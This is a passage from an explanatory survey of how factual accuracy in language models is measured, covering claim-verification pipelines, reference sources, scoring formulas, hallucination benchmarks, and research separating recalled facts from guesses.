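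Unlike the GPTKB check, the program searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's claims cannot influence which evidence it finds. If a model invented a marriage and the program searched for both names, the results would favour pages that mention the two people together, whatever their real connection. Searching for the subject alone avoids this but is less likely to find a page about a minor detail, so some claims that a more specific search could have settled will remain unverifiable.

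For the second reference, Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 websites for quality, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. Britannica got the maximum score of 100, Reuters 94 and WebMD 72. The program fetches up to three pages from sites that score at least 60. It excludes Wikipedia and its sister sites because they would only repeat the first reference.

Sites outside the list of 133 also qualify if their addresses end in .edu, .gov or .org, because they get a default score of 70, although anyone can register a .org address. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample that had no Wikipedia article, 122 had no usable page after filtering. Saeed and Razniewski exclude these subjects from their web results, which therefore lean towards better-documented subjects.

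The judge is instructed not to count missing evidence against a claim. If a claim says a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted", but if the evidence only mentions that the school is in Paris, the verdict is "unverifiable". The program also searches the judge's explanation of each refutation for phrases such as "does not mention", and changes the verdict to "unverifiable" if it finds one. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

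GPT-5-mini's article on the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a conference on language technology, shows how much the reference matters. The program extracted ten claims.

| Reference | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Wikipedia, then curated websites for the six open claims | 9 | 0 | 1 |

A method with only two labels and only Wikipedia would have marked six of the ten claims "not supported", at least five of them because of gaps in Wikipedia. If all the supported verdicts are right, between 40% and 100% of the claims are true based on Wikipedia alone. Using both references narrows the range to between 90% and 100%, with only the tenth claim unresolved.

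This example is favourable because academic conferences leave an extensive record online, much of it on university and .org sites that the filter accepts. Across the subjects that Wikipedia lacks, 42% of claims could not be verified from the curated websites, even when the program found usable pages.

### Newer pipelines

Since 2025, much of the work on these pipelines has aimed to make them faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and judge all the claims in an answer together, using evidence from a batch of searches on the answer's sentences. FIRE (2025) takes one claim at a time and keeps searching until it can judge the claim. The older methods are still in use. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

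In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted how many searches each method makes to check one answer. SAFE averaged 107, FIRE 38, FActScore 36, VeriScore 19 and VeriFastScore 16. Many of these searches return the same pages, because claims about one person or event need much the same evidence.

EAVer, their own system, averages about three. It groups the claims that concern the same person, event or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If every rating in a group is high, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence and uses the summary for the whole group. On both of Zheng and colleagues' test sets, its verdicts matched the reference labels better overall than those of the search-based systems they compared it with. But it searches less partly because it lets the judge rely on its own memory.

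### When the evidence is circular

When a language model judges another model's claims from memory, it is guessing too. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without giving it any evidence, whether the claims in biographies it had written were true. It accepted 90% of them, while human annotators found support for 58%. When given passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 65%. It also accepted too many claims in InstructGPT's biographies, so the problem is not limited to a model judging its own work. Fabrications are usually believable, and a model with no record of the person has little reason to reject them.

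Stronger models accept fewer unsupported claims, but still too many. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted 42% of the claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported. Some of those claims may have been true even though the annotators found no evidence for them, but a model's verdict from memory is not independent evidence that they were.

A judge may not use the evidence it is given. Hu and colleagues chose a judge from a different developer, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it only whether the snippets implied the triple, not whether the triple was true. An investigator can test whether a judge follows such an instruction by replacing the evidence with a page about an unrelated subject. A judge that relies on the evidence should then find almost every claim unverifiable.

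The evidence may also come from a language model. Elon Musk's company xAI does not disclose how it produces the articles in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia it launched in 2025. Saeed and Razniewski scored how similar its vocabulary was to Wikipedia's, from 0 to 1, on 1,000 heavily edited subjects. Grokipedia scored 0.49, and articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory scored 0.26. They take the higher score as a sign that Grokipedia rewrites text retrieved from Wikipedia. If they are right, search results from both encyclopedias may be one source counted twice. And if a model has added a fabrication to an article, a search can return it as evidence for the same fabrication elsewhere.

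LLMpedia adds to this risk by publishing about 1.3 million model-written articles online under a licence that lets anyone copy them. The site warns readers that the text may be false, but a copy might omit the warning. Methods that search the open web, such as SAFE and VeriScore, could retrieve such pages. LLMpedia's own check blocks the answer engine Perplexity and gives unlisted commercial sites a score of 35, which is too low to qualify. However, the check cannot recognise model-written text on a university or .org site.

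Even a page that people wrote may not be independent of the model. Wikipedia is probably in the training data of most large models, so a model can learn a mistake from it and then find support for the mistake there. Min and colleagues describe a Wikipedia sentence that credits the film *Kick* with winning Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director. A table on Wikipedia lists only one, and the news article cited for the sentence does not support it. PerplexityAI repeated the sentence, and a judge who retrieved only that sentence would have marked the claim as supported. SimpleQA's requirement of two different websites offers some protection against such errors if neither site copied the other.

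## Scoring the claims

Once a judge has given its verdicts, an investigator can turn them into several different scores. Let n_s, n_r and n_u be the numbers of claims marked supported, refuted and unverifiable, and let N be their total. Saeed and Razniewski use four scores:

true rate = n_s / N

false rate = n_r / N

unverifiable rate = n_u / N

decided precision = n_s / (n_s + n_r)

The true, false and unverifiable rates add up to 100%. Decided precision, which Saeed and Razniewski call precision, leaves out the unverifiable claims. The true rate is the share of claims that the evidence supports, so the share that is actually true can be much higher.

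### Several headlines from one audit

Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random articles from GPT-5-mini's part of LLMpedia and checked the 567 whose subjects have a Wikipedia article. The true rate was 68.4%, the false rate 1.2%, the unverifiable rate 30.5% and decided precision 97.1%. Someone could use this audit to report either that nearly a third of the model's claims lack support or that 97% of its claims are correct.

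Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam widely used to test models, and conclude that such exams overstate reliability. If they had used decided precision, the model would have scored higher on its own articles than on the exam. Neither comparison is like for like, because MMLU has an answer key and so has no unverifiable answers.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Dividing 68.4 by 68.4 + 1.2 gives a decided precision of 98.3%. Saeed and Razniewski get 97.1% because they score each article separately and then average the scores. Suppose one article has nine supported claims and one refuted, while another has one supported, one refuted and eight unverifiable. Their decided precisions are 90% and 50%, which average 70%, but pooling the claims gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. Averaging by article gives a refuted claim more weight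 when few other claims in the article are supported or refuted.

All these figures exclude the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article. Counting their claims as unverifiable would lower the true rate to about 39%. When Saeed and Razniewski used the curated websites as the reference, they found usable evidence for 779 of the 1,000 subjects, and the true rate for those was 56.5%.

### How many of the claims could be true

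If every verdict is right, the supported claims are true, the refuted ones are false, and an unknown share q of the unverifiable ones are true. The true share of all the claims is then

true share = 0.684 + 0.305 · q

This gives 68.4% if none of the unverifiable claims are true and 98.9% if all of them are. These limits are approximate because verdicts can be wrong. A human annotator who reviewed 33 of the judge's refutations based on Wikipedia agreed with 82% of them.

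In their paper on the LLMpedia website, Saeed and Razniewski describe the model's main failure in the audit as "silence, not error". However, the silence is in the reference, which lacks the information to check some of the claims the model made. Errors could also be more common than the false rate suggests. If only 4% of the unverifiable claims are false, they contain as many falsehoods as the judge found in all the other claims.

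Decided precision would be a good estimate of the true share if the evidence settled true and false claims equally often. Let π be the true share, a the chance that the evidence confirms a true claim, and b the chance that it contradicts a false one. Then

true rate = π · a

false rate = (1 − π) · b

Several combinations of these values produce the audit's 68.4% and 1.2%.

| True share (π) | True claims that the evidence confirms (a) | False claims that the evidence contradicts (b) |
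|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 72% | 24% |
| 90% | 76% | 12% |
| 80% | 86% | 6% |
| 70% | 98% | 4% |

An incomplete reference can rarely contradict a claim about something like an award, so b is probably lower than a. The bottom row is also unlikely, because a single Wikipedia article would have to confirm nearly every true claim about its subject. So most of the model's claims are probably true, but we can't tell from the audit whether 2% or 15% of them are false.

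Other results in the same study suggest that gaps in Wikipedia are not the only reason for unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski compared three models on 1,000 subjects that all three had written about, using the same Wikipedia pages. The true rates were 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Combined with the decided precisions, these rates imply that roughly 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 17% of Llama's were unverifiable. Since the reference was the same, the difference must come from what the models wrote. Llama may have included more obscure but true details. It probably also made up more, because Wikipedia refuted roughly 4% of its claims, compared with about 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's.

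The false rate also varies between samples from the same model. In a test of 500 other GPT-5-mini articles written with the same settings, 89.5% of claims were supported, 4.5% refuted and 6.0% unverifiable. Far more of these claims could be settled using Wikipedia, and the false rate was almost four times as high.

### How the scores change with depth

The next table shows the scores for GPT-5-mini by number of steps from the start of the crawl. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible true share.

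| Steps | Articles checked | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable | Decided precision | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 94–98% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% | 85–99% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% | 80–99% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% | 73–99% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% | 69–99% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 56–99% |

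The upper limit hardly changes while the lower limit falls by 38 points, so these figures can't show whether the model becomes less accurate. Even the 56.0% figure excludes the roughly half of subjects at six steps that have no Wikipedia article.

About 96% of the encyclopedia's subjects are at least four steps from the start, so an audit of only the first few steps would make the whole encyclopedia look more accurate than it is.

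### Comparing LLMpedia with the GPTKB audits

In their GPTKB audits, Hu and colleagues (GPT-4o-mini) and Ghosh and colleagues (GPT-4.1) use the verdict "plausible" for triples that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. Hu and colleagues also use "implausible". The table counts both verdicts as undecided.

| | GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) | LLMpedia (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
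| Claims | Triples | Triples | Up to ten statements per article |
| Evidence | Five search snippets for subject and object | Five search snippets for subject and object | The subject's Wikipedia article |
| Sample | 1,000 triples | 100 triples per layer | 567 articles |
| Supported | 31% | 75% | 68.4% |
| Undecided | 61% plausible, 1% implausible | 5.5% plausible | 30.5% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
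| Decided precision | 82% | 79% | 97.1% |

GPT-4.1 has a much higher true rate than GPT-4o-mini, but also a higher false rate and slightly lower decided precision. The share of triples that are actually true could be anywhere from 31% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini and from 75% to 80.5% for GPT-4.1, so these audits alone can't establish which model's triples are more accurate.

Differences in the triples may explain much of the drop in "plausible" verdicts. "Features" was one of the most common relations in the GPT-4o-mini crawl, and its objects are often loose descriptions that few web pages would confirm or contradict. The most common relations in the GPT-4.1 crawl included "located in", "occupation" and "country", which are easier to check with a search. GPT-4.1 also produced fewer than half as many triples per entity, and may have left out minor details.

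LLMpedia's false rate of 1.2% can't be compared directly with GPTKB's 19.5% either. LLMpedia's judge may refute a claim only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. The program also extracts at most ten claims per article, though articles average nearly 900 words, and it skips vague or hedged claims. In GPTKB, by contrast, every triple in a layer had the same chance of being sampled.

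Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running three models on about 20,000 entities each and checking the triples in the same way. Web snippets supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from the larger GPT-4o. One weakness is that Llama 3.1 70B judged all the triples, including its own.

Ghosh and colleagues manually checked 50 triples that they could not confirm and found that most had wrong objects. One triple named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented a different district in the 19th century. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an unconfirmed claim is true but obscure. The check can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Ghosh and colleagues do not say how many triples they examined to find these 50.

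### How much 100 checked claims can show

A sample gives only an estimate of the score for the whole set. If a share p of n randomly chosen claims is supported, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

If 75% of 100 sampled claims are correct, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points, so the true rate for the whole set could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. The margin on a difference between two such samples is about 12 points. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy did not noticeably decline across layers, but with 100 triples per layer, they could easily have missed a fall of several points from one layer to another.

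Breaking the results down by topic leaves even fewer triples in each group. Ghosh and colleagues report that 72.7% of political triples were true, 27.3% false and none plausible, and suggest that the model mirrors polarised political discourse. They do not give the number of political triples, but 8 true and 3 false would produce these percentages, so the sample may have been too small to include a plausible one.

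Estimating how often a rare verdict occurs takes a larger sample. If 1.2% of claims are refutable, a random sample of 100 has about a 30% chance of containing none. A sample with no refutable claims would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The formula also assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same article tend to be right or wrong together. The true rate of LLMpedia's articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If the 567 randomly chosen articles vary as much, the margin of error on their 68.4% true rate is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 if their roughly 5,700 claims were treated as independent.

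Checking more claims against the same reference reduces the sampling error, but only better evidence can narrow the gap between the lowest and highest possible values of the true share.

### Counting "I don't know"

The scores so far cover only claims the model made. With a fixed set of questions, an investigator can also count how often the model declined to answer.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. Any other answer is graded as not attempted. If the question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, "Michio Sugeno" is correct, an answer that gives Sugeno and another person as possibilities is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

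Wei and colleagues, who designed SimpleQA, combine the grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is now the share attempted, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a)

One more guess raises the F-score (F) if its chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 60% therefore gains by guessing whenever the guess has more than a 30% chance of being right. Since F cannot exceed 100%, a guess with more than a 50% chance always helps.

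Kalai and colleagues propose making the required confidence explicit. The instructions give a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p in its answer can expect

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

points, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains an expected 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses an expected 0.6.

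The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. In Bang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-405B declined far more questions than GPT-4o. Llama answered about 11% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

| Score | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 32% | 53% |
| F-score | 45% | 54% |
| Points per 100 questions, threshold 50% (wrong answer costs 1) | 21 | 10 |
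| Points per 100 questions, threshold 75% (wrong answer costs 3) | −1 | −76 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Llama if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two thirds of a point, and lower if the penalty is larger. Neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a penalty of one point in its own test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. The main score is

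index = 100 · (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, only three models scored above zero, because the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best result listed in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on 1 November 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, followed with 48 and 46. Only some of the questions are public, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were almost identical on average, which suggests that models have not gained much from seeing the public ones in training.

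The same page reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The published figures can be used to estimate how two of the leading models reached their scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 54 | 46 |
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
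| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. Although its hallucination rate was about 69%, roughly three quarters of its full answers were correct, compared with 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, because it was not among the top three on the index.

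The company also uses these scores in its overall ranking of models. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of version 5.0 of that ranking, and avoiding hallucinations, as defined above, counts for 5%.

### When an unsupported citation counts as a hallucination

GPT-5-mini had a false rate of 1.2% in LLMpedia's random sample but a hallucination rate of 75.9% on the *HALLUHARD* benchmark (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026). The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Models must cite a source for every factual claim, except in the programming questions.

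The score for the three domains with citations is

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and verifiable

A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source can't be found or does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, the model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as hallucinated, so subtracting the hallucination rate from 100% does not give the share of true claims.

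Most failures were in a claim's content rather than its reference. On research questions without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong in 38.6% of claims, and the source did not support the content in 83.9%. A model may well have learned a paper's title, which appears in many places, without having learned the paper's details.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
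|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These averages combine different units. For programming, one invented package or function makes the whole response count as hallucinated, while the other three domains count individual claims. GPT-5-mini's rate was 54.7% for programming and over 92% for research and medical questions. Newer models have replaced the leading ones in this table.

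For the other domains, Fan and colleagues judged at most five randomly chosen claims per response, to keep models from improving their rate by making fewer claims. However, a model that makes only five safe claims can still get a better rate than one that makes fifty, most of them right. The rate also doesn't measure how many correct claims a model makes. When Claude Opus 4.5 used high instead of low reasoning effort on legal questions, the number of sampled claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, because more responses had at least five. The number that passed the check rose by about a quarter, but the hallucination rate fell only from 46.2% to 44.8%.

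### Scoring long answers

The developers of SAFE proposed a score called F1@K that rewards long answers for both accuracy and quantity. The investigator chooses K, the number of supported claims that a reader would want. If an answer has S supported and U unsupported claims, then

P = S / (S + U)

R = S / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

P is the share of claims that are supported, and R is the share of the target that the answer reaches. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

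Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 80, of which 64 are supported. With K set to 64, the short answer scores 0.27 and the long one 0.89. With K set to 10, the short answer scores 1 and the long one still scores 0.89. A reader who wants a brief summary would therefore need a lower K than one who wants a full biography.

The investigator chooses K rather than setting it to the number of facts in the domain, so R does not measure coverage. F1@K also treats unverifiable claims as unsupported, so it depends on the reference as much as the true rate does. With K set to 10, checking the same GPT-5-mini article on the computational linguistics conference against the curated websites as well as Wikipedia would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.9.

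## Right answers that were guessed, and known facts that come out wrong

Scores such as the true rate measure whether a model's claims are correct, but not where the claims came from. If someone asks a model where the author Astrid Lindgren was born, it may answer "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because her name sounds Swedish. A model may also give a wrong answer even though it has stored the correct fact.

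A lucky guess still belongs in the true subset, but whether the model guessed or recalled an answer matters for predicting its other answers. A model that infers birthplaces from names will be wrong about people with Swedish names who were born elsewhere, so a test with few such people will make it look more reliable than it is. When a model answers incorrectly, a better question may bring out the right fact, but only if the model has stored it.

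### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions in a test and guesses the rest. If its guesses are right with probability g, its accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k) · g

and solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and its guesses are right 40% of the time, the share of answers it knows, k, is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 50%. The other 20 points of accuracy come from guessing correctly on 40% of the remaining half.

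The guess rate g depends on the kind of question. For birthdays it is about 1 in 365, so the correction changes almost nothing. For nationalities it can be high, so small errors in g matter. In the example, raising g from 40% to 50% lowers k from 50% to 40%.

The simplest estimate of the guess rate g is the score of a baseline that always gives the most common answers. On LAMA's Wikidata facts, that baseline scored 22.0% and BERT-large scored 32.3%, which would mean BERT knew about 13% of the facts. But a model can guess better than this baseline by using clues in names. An investigator can measure this by asking about invented people. Suppose a model says that every invented person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden, and 80% of the real people in the test with such names were born there. The guess rate for this group is 80%, so an accuracy of 90% would mean the model knows only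 half the answers.

The formula assumes that the model answers every question, that g is right for the questions it doesn't know, and that it never gets a known fact wrong. If it states known facts correctly only with probability r, the formula becomes

k = (a − g) / (r − g)

With r at 90%, the first example gives 60% instead of 50%. Both versions estimate only the share of answers the model knows, and can't identify which correct answers were guesses.

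### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a way to collect examples of each. They applied three tests to the words predicted by three older open models (GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2) after a prompt such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in".

1. The prediction must be of the right type, such as a place name. Otherwise the model is only continuing a text.
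2. It must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same question. Otherwise it counts as guesswork.
3. No shortcut should explain it. One filter looks for words shared by the subject and the answer, and another for names that suggest a nationality. A third looks for phrases that favour one answer whoever the subject is, as when a model predicts London for "Adam Doe was born in".

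A prediction counts as exact recall if it passes all three tests, is correct, and concerns a subject popular enough on Wikipedia that the model has probably memorised the fact.

The researchers collected clear examples of heuristics by using prompts about invented people, about whom a model can't have stored anything. They still found 8,352 prompt-prediction pairs for GPT-2 XL that passed the consistency test. A model can therefore give the same answer to many wordings of a question even when it has stored nothing about the subject.

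Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. They judged that 510 of these predictions probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were unlikely to be memorised because the subjects were obscure. The filters detect only that a shortcut was available, so these figures are not counts of lucky guesses. For example, a model may know where Lindgren was born even though her name suggests the answer.

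The categories correspond to differences inside the network. The researchers disrupted the network's representation of the subject's name, then restored its internal activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the prediction back. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last part of the name had a clear effect only for exact recall. Yet the average over a mixture of all three kinds of prediction looked much the same as exact recall, even though two thirds of the mixture was heuristics and guesswork. A study that treats every correct answer as recalled could therefore draw conclusions that don't apply to most of its examples.

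### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"), a procedure for finding the opposite kind of error. They tested three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

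Each model first answered every question six times, after seeing three example questions with answers. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They set aside the few questions with mixed results. They then used different prompts to ask again about the known facts. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
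|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in the style of an invented persona | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story, with typing errors, about a weaker student who only needs to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 24%", is a share of the known questions and comes from prompts that contained false answers. Milder prompts also caused errors. Llama normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful.

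The errors could also have causes other than the prompts. The first three kinds of prompt included one example question, whereas the knowledge test included three, which could explain some of the errors. The knowledge test also can't distinguish recall from a stable heuristic. A model that guesses the same ocean six times for a deep-sea trench will count as knowing the answer, and a new prompt may change the guess.

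Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to answer precisely "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions and at most about 3% of those on unknown ones. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the models had already answered all the known questions correctly with another prompt. Even so, rewording the prompt may help with known facts, while unknown ones need an outside source.

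*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) follows up on this work by adding the model's certainty as a second axis, dividing wrong answers into four groups.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer known | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Correct answer unknown | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of one), its lead over the next most likely token, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, measures and question sets, the model counted as certain in 9–43% of its errors on known questions. If a model gets 10% of known questions wrong and is certain in 30% of those cases, it is confidently wrong on 3% of known questions.

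These confident errors also persist across prompts, so asking again is less likely to expose them. On Natural Questions, confident errors from different groups of prompts overlapped by 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random samples of errors.

*HACK* also tests the distinction between known and unknown facts by shifting the models' internal activity in a direction typical of correct answers, which adds no new information. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of errors on questions about known facts and 5–7% on questions about unknown facts. The distinction therefore seems real, though the models had probably stored some of the facts counted as unknown.

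### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

Larger models have stored far more facts, so a greater share of their errors may be failures of recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models, from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is one it stored but can't retrieve.

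Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the source text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one version the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question that replaces the last sentence. They turn reasoning off so that the model can't work out the answer step by step, and they call a fact "encoded" if the model succeeds in either version.

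They call a fact "known" if the model can also answer four questions without the source text. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times and succeeds if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Every fact then gets one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
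|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning, and still failed to recall 11–12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

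The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each question would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99% of facts, but would answer all four knowledge questions correctly for only 66%. The results for each direction are easier to interpret. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and the reversed questions for 74%. A gap remains, but for anyone who needs only one direction, it is smaller than the headline figure. The source text may also help a model narrow down the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that were hard to guess from it.

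The comparison between popular and obscure pages is more convincing because the same rule applies to both. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from four answers. This suggests that the model had stored the connection but could not produce the name unaided. So when GPT-4.1 failed the reversed questions about marriages from its crawl, it had not necessarily invented the marriages.

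Calderon and Yona (2026), in a summary for Google Research with the same title, conclude that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models have stored than from larger models or more data. The evidence is limited to facts from Wikipedia, so it can't show how much a model has stored about the many subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### How reasoning helps recall

When models trained to reason failed to recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered it in 40–65% of cases if they had encoded the fact and 5–20% if they had not. It is surprising at first that reasoning helps, because a fact such as where a band played its first gig can't be deduced.

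In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models' answers with reasoning on and off, using SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Reasoning increased the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gains were no larger for questions labelled as complex, so breaking a problem into steps was probably not their main cause.

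One explanation is that a longer text gives the network more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct. Its last row simulates keeping only reasoning that states facts and gets them all right.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
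|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning with only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which supports the explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. With these facts the model named Birendra, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Over many samples, a short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of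 reasoning, but on single answers filler alone accounts for most of the improvement in the table.

Facts that a model recalls in this way can be false. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

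Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Comparing answers to the same question reduced the difference but did not remove it. The researchers did not insert the false facts, so their comparison can't show that those facts caused the wrong answers. The WACK prompts provide more direct evidence, because including false answers to other questions made the models more likely to get known facts wrong.

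Training a model to reason can have a different effect from letting it reason before it answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked mathematics problems and tested it on *PRISM*, their benchmark with separate tasks for wrong and missing knowledge. Its error rate rose from 43% to 67% on the wrong-knowledge tasks and from 12% to 30% on the missing-knowledge tasks. However, it also became much worse at following instructions, so the training may have damaged the model generally without erasing particular facts.

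### Tests for a sample of claims

An investigator can run four tests on a sample of claims from the candidate set.

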